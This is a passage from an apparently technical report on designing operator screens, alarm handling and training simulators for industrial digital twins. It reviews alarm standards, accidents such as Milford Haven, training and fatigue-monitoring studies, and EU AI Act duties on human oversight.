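The band covers only the errors that engineers included in the calculation, so it would not have revealed the film on the optical probe. A strip below the trend could show the residuals, with their normal range shaded, but the film's steady residual of 0.07 would be hard to see within the normal spread of 0.36. Adding up the residuals over time makes a steady bias easier to see. After $n$ hourly readings, the bias adds up to $0.07n$ and chance variation to about $0.36\sqrt{n}$, so the bias reaches three times the chance variation only after about 240 readings, or ten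 days into a two-week run.

The same screen should therefore also show evidence that has not passed through the twin, such as alkali use and laboratory results.

Operators also need time to interpret information about uncertainty. In *Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (Shin, Rothrock and Prabhu, 2024), 30 college students repaired a circuit that imitated the sensor wiring of a machine tool. Half followed a fault tree, which led them through the possible causes in a logical order. The other half used a simulated AI system that gave the probability that each component had failed. The researchers chose the probabilities so that both groups would need eight attempts, so the AI advice could not save any steps.

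The fault-tree group finished in 477 seconds on average and the AI group in 563 (p = 0.03). Shin and colleagues think the interface probably caused the difference, and estimate that showing only two options would save 8.4 seconds and cut mental load by 15%. With real probabilities, the AI system might have saved enough attempts to make up for the reading time. Still, a list of nine probabilities is probably too long to read while an alarm is sounding.

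### Trying a move before making it

An operator can test a change of feed on the twin before making it. The screen might plot three forecasts: one with the feed unchanged, one with the twin's recommendation and one with the operator's own idea.

A simulation screen that closely resembles the live one is dangerous because an operator might cut the feed in the simulation, turn to another alarm and believe that the real feed has changed. A different background, a permanent label and a separate step for sending the setting to the pump would help. Simulation results also go out of date, so an operator who ran a simulation from the 2:00 readings should rerun it before acting on it at 2:40.

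On the night of the faulty pump, simulating the recommended cut would have misled the operator, because the model would have shown lactate falling and the twin's diagnosis would have looked right. Changing the model's past inputs would have been more useful. The operator could have raised the model's feed figure since eleven o'clock to a fifth more than the counter recorded, and checked whether the model then reproduced the lactate reading of 2.4. If a lack of oxygen reproduced the reading equally well, the operator would know to check the second oxygen probe. Such a tool may be most useful for testing diagnoses, but that requires a screen on which operators can alter the twin's inputs as well as its settings.

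### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

A good trend display is of little use to an operator who spends the whole upset acknowledging alarms. At Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, where operators pumped liquid for hours into a vessel with a closed outlet, the alarms were part of the problem. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, traces the upset to an electrical storm on the morning of July 24, 1994. Lightning started a fire, and staff shut down most of the units but tried to keep the catalytic cracker running when they should have shut it down too.

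Once the blocked vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into a flare line that could not handle it, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of flammable liquid and vapor leaked out and exploded, about five hours after the trouble started. HSE faults the control room screens for giving no overview of the process and says the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

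The investigators counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. If reading an alarm and judging its importance takes ten seconds, the two operators could have got through only 132 of them by working without a pause, with no time left to address the cause.

A twin could have drawn attention to the missing outflow, as it could have at Texas City, but it could also have made the flood of alarms worse. Suppose a twin tracks 30 quantities in each of six bioreactors, and engineers give each quantity five alarms: high and low on the estimate, high and low on the forecast, and one on the residual. That makes 900 new alarms. On a quiet day hardly any would sound, but one faulty pump could set off the alarms on the estimates of glucose, lactate and acidity, then those on their forecasts and residuals, within a few minutes.

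### How many alarms are too many

The two best-known documents on the subject are EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from an association of industrial equipment users that engineers call EEMUA 191, and ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), or ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation. They set similar targets. In steady running, one operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day. A person can manage about twice that at most. In the first ten minutes after a major upset, an operator should receive no more than ten alarms. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten in ten minutes as a flood and allows floods for less than 1% of the time. At Milford Haven, the final alarm rate was about 25 times the limit for an upset, though two operators shared the alarms.

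These targets are useful for finding a bad alarm system, but a plant can meet them and still be unsafe. One percent of a day is 14 minutes, so a plant could comply even if every day it had a flood as long as the one before the Milford Haven explosion. The targets are also based on the number of alarms, not the work each one causes. The operator of the overheating reactor needed 16 minutes to deal with a single alarm, and would have fallen behind if alarms had come every ten minutes.

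Engineers who cite these documents should check the edition. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191 came out in November 2024, and Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that it adds material on remote sites and updates the terminology to match the latest standards. A standards catalog still lists the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 as current, although ISA has announced work on a third revision. IEC published the second edition of IEC 62682, the international standard on alarms, in December 2022. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* still lists the third edition of EEMUA 191 and a 2015 version of the international standard.

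The American standard for operator screens is ISA's *Human Machine Interfaces for Process Automation Systems* (2015), known as ISA-101.01. Its international counterpart is IEC's *Human machine interfaces for process automation systems* (2024), or IEC 63303. Both treat an interface as something a plant designs, uses and maintains over a life cycle. For a twin that retrains, this should mean reviewing the screen whenever the model changes what it estimates.

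### What prioritizing, grouping and suppressing can hide

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to delete those that need no response. An alarm should mean that the operator has to act soon. EEMUA's guide has separate sections on alerts, events and prompts, which do not need a quick response. A forecast that lactate will pass its limit tomorrow afternoon could be an alert, which stays on a list until the operator has time for it.

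Prioritizing means ranking the remaining alarms by how serious the consequences are and how soon the operator has to act. A common guideline is to give about 5% of alarms the highest priority, 15% a medium one and 80% the lowest. If the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had followed this pattern, about 14 would have been in the top group, which is still more than one a minute, but two people could have read them. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, prioritized alarms seemed to help most in the hardest scenario.

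The ranking can hide the alarm that explains the others. A small mismatch between the feed scale and the pump's counter does no harm by itself, so an engineer would probably give it the lowest priority. But on the night of the faulty pump, it was the most informative alarm. Fixed priorities also don't account for the state of the process. Low oxygen, for example, is far more urgent in a dense culture on day ten than in a thin one on day one.

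Grouping replaces several related alarms with one, such as "bioreactor 3 feed". This gives the operator less to read, but if the group's alarm is already on, a second fault in the group may go unannounced unless the alarm sounds again for each new fault. A twin that groups alarms by cause adds another risk, because the group's name is a diagnosis. Under the heading "overfeeding by recipe", high lactate and high alkali use would look fully explained, even if they had another cause. A heading that names only the equipment avoids suggesting a cause.

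Some systems mark the alarm that sounded first, on the theory that it is closest to the cause. This works if every relevant fault has an alarm and all the instruments respond equally fast. The faulty pump had no alarm of its own, so such a system would have marked the lactate alarm.

Suppression removes alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as a pump's low-flow alarm when staff have stopped the pump on purpose. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a set time. Shelving is risky at the end of a shift because the next operator may not know which alarms are silenced, so the handover should include a list of shelved alarms.

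Automatic alarm suppression depends on the software having the correct state of the plant. At Milford Haven the control system showed a shut valve as open, and any suppression logic that used this signal could have hidden the wrong alarms. A twin infers the state from many signals, so one faulty switch may be less likely to cause an error, but the errors that do occur can be harder to trace. The rule for emergency shutdowns also suits critical alarms. The twin may add a warning or rank the other alarms, but it should not be able to silence a critical one. For all other alarms, the operator should be able to open the full list and see which ones the twin has hidden and why.

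### Arranging readings by how operators use them

Many screens look like a drawing of the plant, with each reading next to the equipment it comes from. In an experiment, Shahab and colleagues compared this layout with one that grouped readings by how operators use them. The plant layout showed the temperatures from the top of a distillation column at the top of the screen and the others further down. The alternative showed all the column's temperatures together so that operators could compare them to spot a disturbance, and operators performed better with it.

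Their review does not give the number of participants, the measures or the size of the improvement, and the same researcher led both the review and the experiment. The result is plausible, though, because someone comparing two numbers on different parts of a screen must remember one while looking for the other.

For the bioreactor, a layout based on location would put the scale with the feed tank, the counter with the pump and the lactate reading with the vessel. If the tank, pump and vessel are in different rooms, their readings might well be on different screens. A layout based on use would put all three readings on one feeding panel. But a technician going to replace the pump needs to know where it is, so the plant drawing should remain available. Shahab and colleagues recommend a hierarchy in which the operator moves from an overview down to the details, something the operators at Milford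 Haven lacked.

### Showing the physical limits of the process

Grouping by use requires the designer to know what operators will compare. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, is meant to help with faults that nobody foresaw. The designer works out which physical laws and limits the process must obey, then draws them so that violations are visible. Palmer and colleagues recommend the method for digital twins.

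An ecological display for the bioreactor could start with two upright bars. One shows how much feed has left the tank according to the scale, and the other shows how much the pump has delivered according to its counter. A line joins the tops of the bars and is level when the readings agree. On the night of the faulty pump, the scale might have shown 18 liters since eleven o'clock and the counter 15, and the line would have sloped. The operator could have seen that three liters were unaccounted for without a fault library that listed worn pumps.

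Next to the bars, a second picture could follow the glucose. What went in must equal what the cells consumed plus what built up in the liquid:

$$\text{fed}-\text{consumed}-\text{built up}=0.$$

A third display could show the cells' oxygen use as a rising column, with a line marking the most the gas supply can deliver. The gap between them is the operator's margin. With a dense culture, the operator would see this gap shrink for hours before any alarm sounded.

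The twin can make this kind of display misleading. No instrument measures how much glucose the cells consume, so the twin has to estimate it. If it subtracts the glucose that built up from the amount the pump's counter recorded going in, the balance will always come to zero. The display would then look normal even with a broken pump, a drifting probe or both. The balance is worth showing only if the twin estimates consumption from something else, such as the oxygen the cells use, and the display should mark the figure as an estimate.

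Jamieson, who doubts that much can be learned about real plants from experiments on students with simplified systems, tested ecological displays under more realistic conditions. In a study published in 2007, professional operators handled events on an industrial simulator of a petrochemical process. They used either conventional displays, an ecological display, or an ecological display with added information about their tasks. Operators with the task information finished sooner and made fewer control moves than those with conventional displays.

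This is better evidence than most in the field because the participants did this work for a living. It doesn't show that balances and limits alone are enough, since the best-performing display also included help with the tasks. The study also didn't involve a twin whose estimates could be wrong. A plant that wants to use the method would do best to start with one or two balances based on readings from real instruments, like the pair of bars for the feed.

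### Screens that adapt and screens that people wear

Palmer and colleagues want interfaces to adapt to each user's role, experience and preferences, and to the state of the process. A novice would get more detail than an expert, and faulty equipment would take up more of the screen. In Shahab and colleagues' example of setting up a machine, experts type in a tool's code, while beginners get pictures and step-by-step instructions. Some experimental systems also react to the operator's stress or workload.

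Adapting the screen to the operator's workload is appealing during an alarm flood, but that is also when a mistake would do the most harm. The software would be removing information when the operator most needs it, and its selection of which readings matter could be wrong. Operators also learn where readings appear, so the software should not replace the oxygen reading in the top left corner with something else because it has detected stress. And two people discussing a problem over the phone need to see the same screen.

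Shahab and colleagues report that real-time adaptation of interfaces remains largely experimental, and that most industrial interfaces are the same for everyone. They attribute this to the frequent software updates, on-site customization and rigorous validation that adaptation would require. An interface that adapts to three levels of operator expertise, four stages of the process and three levels of workload has 36 versions, so testing each in 20 scenarios takes 720 tests instead of 20. A drug plant can get part of the benefit by adapting only to the stage of the run, with one screen for start-up and another for steady growth, and letting the operator switch between them.

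Augmented reality places text and pictures over the user's view of the real equipment. It suits people on the plant floor whose hands are occupied. Palmer and colleagues cite a review of 118 publications on combining it with digital twins, which concluded that researchers still have to find out what users need.

In a small trial by Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Operational Twins*, eight industrial operators inspected electrical cabinets in a simulated factory over five days. With paper checklists, an inspection took about 12 minutes and the error rate was 18%. With a headset that showed instructions and let them record faults by voice, it took about 9.5 minutes and the error rate was 12.5%. The operators also reported less mental effort with the headset.

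Liu and colleagues present these results as a comparison of work before and after the headset was introduced, so some of the gain may come from practice. They had planned to compare their adaptive guidance with fixed instructions in a headset, but report no figures for the fixed version. The trial therefore can't show whether the AI helped or whether any hands-free checklist would have done as well. The system predicted the operator's next action correctly in just over 70% of cases at critical points. That may be good enough for a reminder about a skipped step, but an operator who got a wrong prompt almost three times in ten would soon stop reading the prompts.

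Cabinet inspection is a fixed sequence of steps, unlike diagnosing a bioreactor. A process plant could start more modestly, for example by showing the scale's reading to the person at the pump. Liu and colleagues mention discomfort during long use, poor sensor data in cluttered or noisy surroundings, and network delays. Where flammable vapor may be present, the plant also needs a headset that cannot ignite it.

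### Testing screens with the people who will use them

The developers of the tool for predicting process times replaced their first interface after production planners complained that it needed a manual. The developers of a twin's screen can also learn from operators, even without a running process. They can replay the night of the faulty pump on a mock-up, give no instructions, and see whether each operator finds the cause.

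A few participants are enough to find the common problems. If a confusing feature misleads one operator in three, the chance that it misleads at least one of five testers is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5\approx0.87.$$

The chance of catching a feature that misleads one operator in ten is only 41%, so rarer problems need more testers or several rounds. The testers should come from different shifts and include someone new, because the most experienced operator may find the scale reading from memory wherever the designer puts it.

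Operators may prefer a clean screen that leaves out the one reading they need. Instead of asking which screen they prefer, developers would do better to record whether operators found the right cause, how long they took, and what they believed the feed rate and lactate to be at the end of the replay. The replay should also include both a night when the twin is wrong and one when it is right, because a screen that makes operators reject everything the twin reports would pass a test that included only nights when it was wrong.

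## Training operators and measuring what they understand

Replaying the night of the faulty pump can test both the screen and the operator, and it gives the operator practice that ordinary shifts rarely offer. Suppose a plant has such a fault once every two years and runs around the clock in twelve-hour shifts. An operator who works 200 of the year's 730 shifts will meet the fault about once in seven years. Two out of three operators with three years' experience will never have seen it.

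### Why written procedures are not enough

A written procedure works well for planned tasks, such as changing a pump. When something unexpected happens, the operator first has to work out which procedure applies. When lactate was high, the night operator could have opened the page on overfeeding, low oxygen or dirty probes and followed it correctly without checking the pump.

Colombo, Nazir and colleagues argue in *Experiment-based Decision Making in Complex Systems* (2014) that classroom training usually leaves out abnormal situations. When a course does cover them, trainees hear another person's account of an emergency, including anything that person misunderstood. They may also become overconfident because they have never felt the pressure of a real emergency.

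Colombo and colleagues were promoting a simulator, so they had a reason to find fault with slides. But BP's Texas City refinery fits their description. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had cut the refinery's central training staff from 28 to eight, and that operators had no simulator on which to practice startups and upsets. The operators had a written startup procedure, but they usually didn't follow the filling level it specified.

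### How unused skills fade

People also lose skills they don't use. In a 1998 meta-analysis of 53 articles, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that after more than a year without practice, people scored an average of 1.4 standard deviations lower than when their training was fresh. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then does worse than about 92% of people did at first. The losses were larger for tasks that depend on thinking and accuracy than for physical tasks, so skill at diagnosing faults probably fades faster than skill at turning valves.

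A formula from ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, helps explain why a single training session is not enough. It gives the strength of a memory as

$$B=\ln\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{t_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{t_2}}+\dots+\frac{1}{\sqrt{t_n}}\right),$$

where each $t$ is the time since the person last learned or used the fact on one particular occasion. If $B$ falls below a threshold, the person can't recall it. With time in months, the sum in brackets is 1.00 a month after a single session and 0.29 after a year. A second session halfway through the year raises the final figure to 0.70. Holding both sessions at the start would give 0.58 at the end of the year, although the operator would be better prepared for the first six months.

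The formula describes how people recall single facts. Finding a faulty pump takes several facts and some judgment, but the formula still supports spreading practice over the year. Running the feed by hand for a few hours each month keeps everyday skills fresh, but it doesn't let operators practice diagnosing a rare pump fault, because the pump is working at the time.

### How a training simulator works

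An operator training simulator lets people practice on a process model that calculates how the plant would respond to each move. The trainee sits at a copy of the control system, with the same screens, alarms and controls as on shift. The instructor has a separate screen with a list of faults and can start one without warning, pause the process, or speed up the slow parts. The simulator records the whole run so the trainee and instructor can replay it together afterwards.

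To recreate the night of the faulty pump, the instructor would set the simulated pump to deliver a fifth more than its counter shows. The model would give the cells the larger amount while the screen showed the smaller one, and the trainee would have the same clues as the night operator. If the trainee accepted the twin's advice and cut the feed, the instructor could later restart the run from 2 a.m. and let the trainee try again, this time checking the feed scale.

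Colombo and colleagues describe a larger version that includes the plant floor. One person works in a replica of the control room, and another stands in a separate room in front of a large three-dimensional projection of the equipment. They can't see or hear each other, so they have to talk by radio, as they would in the plant. The simulator scores them as they work, using rules that experienced operators helped to write.

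### Building the simulator from a twin

A plant with a digital twin already has a process model, which is a large part of the work of building a training simulator. Engineers can copy the model, disconnect the copy from the live instruments and start it from the state of any past batch. The trainee then practices on a close simulation of the plant's own equipment and cells.

A copy of the twin used for training has to produce the readings that the twin normally receives. If trainees will also practice using the twin's advice, the simulator needs two models, one for the plant and one for the twin. When both use the same equations, the simulated twin is right about everything except the faults the instructor adds, and trainees may conclude that its equations are always right. Engineers can avoid this by making the simulated plant slightly different. For example, each cell in the plant model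 could use more oxygen than the twin's equations specify, so that the cell count on the screen is too high and trainees have to discover the error.

Trainees can also learn the wrong response from a wrong model. Suppose the model's equations let cells make lactate only when they have too much glucose. The instructor simulates a failure of the oxygen supply, sees that lactate doesn't rise, and raises it manually. The trainee cuts the feed, the simulated lactate falls, and the simulator gives full marks. In a real tank, the cells would still be short of oxygen, and a trainee who had practiced this repeatedly would make the mistake quickly and confidently.

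Simulators are most likely to teach operators the wrong lesson about rare faults, because engineers have the least data to check the model against. A simulator for the tower at Texas City could easily have had a level gauge that always showed the true level, and operators would have learned to trust the instrument that gave them wrong readings in the accident. Before using a fault in training, engineers should compare the simulation with records of a real occurrence. If no records exist, an experienced operator should at least try the exercise and look for anything implausible.

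Small errors seem to do less harm. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, O'Keefe, McCutchan and colleagues (2025) built a wheeled robot with an arm, along with a virtual copy, to test training for missions to the Moon. They timed both robots over the same short drives and turns, and adjusted the virtual robot's friction until the times roughly matched. The real robot still took about 7.6 seconds to turn a full circle, compared with about 6.5 for the virtual one, and their grippers behaved somewhat differently.

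Half of the 24 people drove the real robot straight away, and the other half first did the task once with the virtual copy. Everyone had up to ten minutes to get used to the controls. Those who had practiced with the virtual copy then straightened a real antenna in 28% less time than the others and knocked it over 85% less often. They also felt 36% less time pressure, though they found the task almost as mentally demanding.

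This is one of the few experiments that measured performance on the real machine after training on a twin. But its comparison group had no practice run, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, so any rehearsal would probably have produced some of the gain. The participants also used the real robot soon after practicing, so they had little time to forget what they had learned.

### What immersion could add

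A desktop simulation runs on an ordinary screen, while immersive virtual reality (VR) surrounds the user with the scene, usually through a headset. Both can use the same content. For example, *Develop and pilot a virtual reality–based bioreactor for biomanufacturing and environmental engineering* (2026) describes a 30-liter bioreactor that students can operate either as a computer game or in VR.

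A headset adds little to a control-room operator's training, because the job takes place at a screen and a desktop simulator can copy it almost exactly. Immersive training is more useful for people on the plant floor, who have to find one valve among dozens and reach it before the situation gets worse.

Colombo and colleagues tested training for this kind of work on 24 chemical engineering students. For 45 minutes, half trained in a three-dimensional virtual refinery and half watched a slide presentation. Each student then played the field operator in a simulated accident in which an excavator broke a pipe and the leaking butane caught fire. The students who had trained in the virtual refinery finished in 248 seconds on average, compared with 298 for the slide group, and needed 11 hints in total, compared with 29. Eight of the 12 identified the leak without help, compared with five of the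 12 in the slide group.

The difference in identifying the leak is weak evidence, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time with groups this small. The differences in time and hints are more convincing. But the test took place in the same virtual refinery where half the students had trained, so those students already knew what it looked like and how to move around it. The experiment doesn't show that they would have found a leak sooner in a real refinery.

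### Virtual practice and real equipment

Drug plants use pH meters to measure acidity, and staff have to calibrate them by a strict procedure. In *Immersive Virtual Reality as a Competitive Training Strategy for the Biopharma Industry*, Wismer, Cordoba and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned trainee operators to learn this task by reading a 20-page procedure, practicing in VR or training in a real laboratory. They then tested the trainees on real equipment.

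Reading the procedure was the least effective way to learn the theory, and the trainees found it the most tiring. VR was nearly as good as real-life training for theory. For practical skills it was 79% as effective, the study's lead author, Philip Wismer, said in an interview reported in *Virtual reality may replace real-life training* (Busch, 2021). Labster, which made the simulation, says the study shows that VR is as efficient and engaging as traditional training, but its summary omits the gap in practical skills. Wismer and colleagues disclosed that two of them worked for Labster and three held warrants (rights to buy shares) in the company.

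VR could still be worthwhile, since it needs no experienced trainer or spare laboratory and gives everyone the same lesson. But Wismer also told Busch that the feel of equipment is still hard to imitate, and that laboratory simulations on ordinary computers seem almost as good as VR. A plant might do best to teach the steps on a desktop computer and use the trainer's time for practice with a real meter.

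Learning to calibrate a meter is also easier than learning to diagnose a problem in a culture. *Virtual reality-based bioreactor digital twin for operator training* (Hassan, Montague and colleagues, 2024) describes a VR simulator that is closer to the operator's job. Trainees set up and run a simulated bioreactor, with a process model that responds to their decisions, and get feedback on how well they handle infrequent events. The UK's National Horizons Centre has used the simulator to train people in biosciences, but that doesn't show they can run a real bioreactor any better afterwards.

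Evidence of skill is scarce elsewhere in the field too. Langendorf (2025) notes that most studies of VR for industrial training focus on usability. *Reforming pedagogy in biotechnology pharmaceutics education*, a 2026 review of teaching methods, reports that simulations work best when trainees have to explore and make decisions, and when the course combines them with hands-on work. Its evidence comes from education, where students are usually assessed by exam rather than on the job.

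There seems to be no controlled trial from 2025 or 2026 in which process operators trained on a simulator and were tested months later on their own plant. One obstacle is that researchers need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two kinds of training. Few plants have 128 operators for one process, so several companies would have to run the trial together. Until they do, plant managers can wait six months after training, test their operators on a fault they haven't practiced, and adjust the refresher sessions to cover what the operators have forgotten.

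### Actions and times

Simulators record every click, so they can measure skill as well as teach it. *Laboratory performance prediction using virtual reality behaviometrics* (Wismer, Soares et al., 2022) studied 55 drug-company employees and 24 students as they worked through the 146 tasks of the pH simulation. The students then did the same job with real equipment, while experts marked whether they performed each of 21 steps correctly.

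Students who took fewer actions in the practical parts of the simulation did better in the real laboratory, probably because they relied less on trial and error. Those who spent longer on the simulation's questions also did better. But their scores on those questions were related only to their written test results, not to how well they handled the meter. A company that certifies people with a quiz may therefore learn little about their practical skill.

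The researchers also used the number of practical actions and the question scores to distinguish experts from novices. The resulting model was right 77% of the time, correctly classifying 79% of experts and 74% of novices. The expert and novice labels came from a questionnaire about people's knowledge, training and job, which measures skill only indirectly.

That accuracy would be too low for deciding who may work alone. Among 80 experts and 20 novices, the model would fail about 17 experts and 15 novices, and pass the other five novices. More than half of the people it failed would therefore be competent. Colombo and colleagues suggest that managers could use simulator scores to choose who goes on shift, but that would require a much better test.

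A plant could learn more about what its operators understand from replays in which the same alarm has different causes. Lactate might rise in ten replays, with the cause in each chosen at random from overfeeding, low oxygen and a faulty pump. An operator who guesses has a 2% chance of naming the right cause in seven or more. The instructor can also pause a replay and ask what lactate will do over the next hour if the feed is cut by a fifth. An operator who understands the process should give different answers for different causes.

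### Eye movements and brain signals

In eye tracking, a camera films infrared light reflected from the eye, and software calculates which part of the screen the person is looking at. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* (Balaji, Shahab and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 11 people who performed 110 tasks on a simulated chemical plant. In each task a reading left its normal range, and the participant had two minutes to correct it before the plant shut down.

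Once participants started adjusting a valve, they looked back and forth between its control and the trend of the disturbed reading more often than before. They seemed to be checking the effect of each adjustment, which the researchers consider typical of experts. But the instructions had told them what would go wrong and which valve to use, so the recordings show how people carry out a known remedy and little about how they would find one. Eye tracking also can't show whether people took in what they saw, as with the AutoCAMS students who opened the right readings and still missed the contradiction.

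Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers use it to estimate how hard a person is thinking, but it doesn't show whether the thinking is correct. A high reading might come from an operator who is comparing possible causes or from one who is lost. Pereira and colleagues point out that EEG requires specialized, intrusive equipment and that movement disturbs the signal. EEG is therefore more practical in a training room, where an instructor can ask trainees what they were thinking when the reading rose.

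### A computer model of the operator

Balaji and colleagues also built what they call a human digital twin, an ACT-R model that imitates a control-room operator. It has 48 if-then rules. When an alarm sounds, the rules direct its simulated gaze to the alarm list and then to the trend of the disturbed reading. The model searches its memory for a valve that has corrected a similar disturbance. If it finds none, it tries a valve, moving it slightly and waiting for the effect. A correct move brings a reward, which makes the model more likely to choose that valve next time, and a wrong move or a shutdown brings a penalty.

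The model repeated the same task in each of 76 runs and corrected the disturbance in 350 of 426 trials, failing once per run on average. This is reasonable evidence that the model learns from its mistakes, but weaker evidence that it can predict whether an operator will cope with a fault nobody has seen before, which is one of its proposed uses. The current version handles only one fault at a time and doesn't represent differences between operators.

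To check the model, the researchers compared its gaze with that of the 11 people and found similar patterns before and after the first valve movement. But the model's gaze pattern was much the same when it failed, although it looked at the relevant places less often. Balaji and colleagues explain that it was looking in the right places but lacked the necessary information in its memory.

A trainee could easily do the same. The researchers suggest showing novices where an expert would look, and cite studies in which this helped air traffic controllers and surgeons. This training might help a new operator find the feed scale sooner. The operator would still have to learn that when a tank loses weight faster than the pump's counter indicates, the pump is faulty or there is a leak.

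### Monitoring fatigue and workload on shift

An operator who did well in the simulator may be too tired to do as well on shift at four in the morning. Wearable sensors might detect this fatigue, but much of the research concerns other jobs. *Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables*, a 2021 review, included 44 studies on workplace fatigue, and 27 of them were about drowsy drivers.

The best-known factory study is Mohapatra, Aravind and colleagues (2024), *Wearable network for multilevel physical fatigue prediction in manufacturing workers*. Most of its 43 participants were university students who did simulated factory work in a laboratory, although Pereira and colleagues describe the participants as workers in a real manufacturing environment. Participants laid sheets of composite material and tied bundles of wires, wearing weighted vests so that an hour of work would tire them as much as a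 full shift. Sensors recorded their heart rate, skin temperature and movements, and they regularly rated their fatigue from 0 to 10. The researchers also tried the system with operators on two factory floors.

On average, the predictions differed from people's own ratings by 2.27 points. If the ratings had been spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 5 would have been off by an average of 2.5. The actual ratings may have been less spread out, which would make guessing more accurate. But the researchers designed the model to penalize errors in one direction more than in the other, which can increase the average error. Either way, a plant could not use predictions this rough to decide that a particular operator must stop work.

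The system also predicted fatigue better for people whose data it had trained on. Accuracy usually falls by 8 to 15 percentage points on new people, according to Urrea's *Real-Time Physiological Fatigue Prediction for Human–Robot Collaborative Manufacturing Using Wearable Sensor Fusion* (2026). Pereira and colleagues describe the problem as poor transfer between demographic groups. Mohapatra and colleagues could not measure this well because their sample included only nine women and four people aged 29 or over. A plant with an older workforce would probably have to collect data from its own operators before relying on such a system.

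In tests with 24 simulated operators, Urrea's own system classified fatigue correctly 89% of the time and gave about 12 minutes' warning before it became severe. Urrea says the system must be tested on people before it is used in a factory.

These systems measure physical tiredness, but control-room operators do mostly seated, mental work. Pereira and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found no reliable way to measure mental workload across different workplaces. Operators can respond slowly for reasons other than overload. Questionnaires interrupt the work, and people who answer them afterwards remember their workload inaccurately. Heart rate is easier to record, but heat, dehydration and emotion also affect it, and an alarm can raise it whether or not the operator is coping.

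For now, the most defensible use of such sensors is to prompt someone to offer the operator help, such as a break or a second person in the control room. Even this could backfire if operators suspect that managers will use the data against them. Pereira and colleagues warn that hidden monitoring can make workers fear for their jobs and privacy, and the law may also restrict it.

A plant can also learn a good deal about its operators without sensors. In Urrea's simulation, three pieces of background information improved accuracy by 5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the muscle sensors. The shift roster is an obvious first source. At Texas City, it would have shown how long the operators had gone without a day off.

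## What laws and standards require

A plant in the European Union that puts fatigue sensors on its operators already has to comply with rules on their use, but most of the European rules on how those operators should oversee a digital twin do not apply yet. A European regulation can be in force for years before companies have to meet all of its duties.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
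| EU AI Act: ban on inferring workers' emotions | Applies since February 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act: support for employees' knowledge of AI | Applies, in a weaker form since July 27, 2026 |
| EU AI Act: human oversight of high-risk systems | Will apply from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Will apply from January 20, 2027 |
| EU guide to making medicines: Annex 22 on AI | Draft |
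| US rules on making medicines | Apply, but guidance on AI and process models does not bind companies |

### What a company may infer about its operators

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prohibits the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from what counts as emotion, and gives the detection of tired pilots and drivers as an example. A sensor that estimates an operator's fatigue therefore probably falls outside the ban.

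The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace covers a camera that rates an operator's frustration, unless the plant uses it for safety reasons. In a hazardous process, a manager could argue that almost any such monitoring is for safety, since an angry operator might misread an alarm. But under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress.

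Monitoring that falls outside the ban may still be subject to other rules. Heart-rate recordings can count as health data, which employers may process only under strict conditions. The AI Act also classifies AI that evaluates workers' performance or behavior as high-risk, with duties that apply from December 2027. Software that monitors operators may therefore face strict rules eight months before any digital twin they oversee does.

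### When a twin counts as high-risk

Many digital twins will never be subject to the AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the European market are high-risk.

To be covered, a twin has to be AI, which roughly means that it infers how to produce its outputs instead of only following rules that people wrote. A twin with a neural network probably qualifies, but one built entirely from growth equations might not, even though an operator could over-rely on it just as easily.

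Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws, or is such a product itself. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that software can be a safety component because its maker intends it to prevent harm or because its failure would endanger people or property. For example, software that only makes a gas boiler more efficient qualifies if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even though the software has no safety purpose. The guidelines are not binding, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a similar rule to the Act.

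Under this test, the twin that turned down the cooling of the overheating reactor would be a safety component even if its supplier sold it to save energy. The bioreactor's twin is harder to classify because its most likely failure would spoil a batch. The draft guidelines exclude purely financial loss but include damage to property, and a ruined culture is arguably both.

The twin also has to be part of a regulated product. A pressure vessel is one, though a whole plant is not, and the more hazardous vessels need an independent assessment. Under the draft guidelines, software that a supplier sells separately as an add-on or remote service can still count as part of the product. A cooling twin sold for use in a pressure vessel could therefore be high-risk, while similar software that the plant's engineers wrote for the control room might not be, even though the operator would face the same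 emergency with either.

The Act also lists high-risk uses directly, including safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's summary of this category includes digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but doesn't mention chemical or drug plants.

### What Articles 14 and 26 demand

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A plant that builds its own twin is both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, the provider must make effective human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

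- understand what it can and can't do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it in a safe state.

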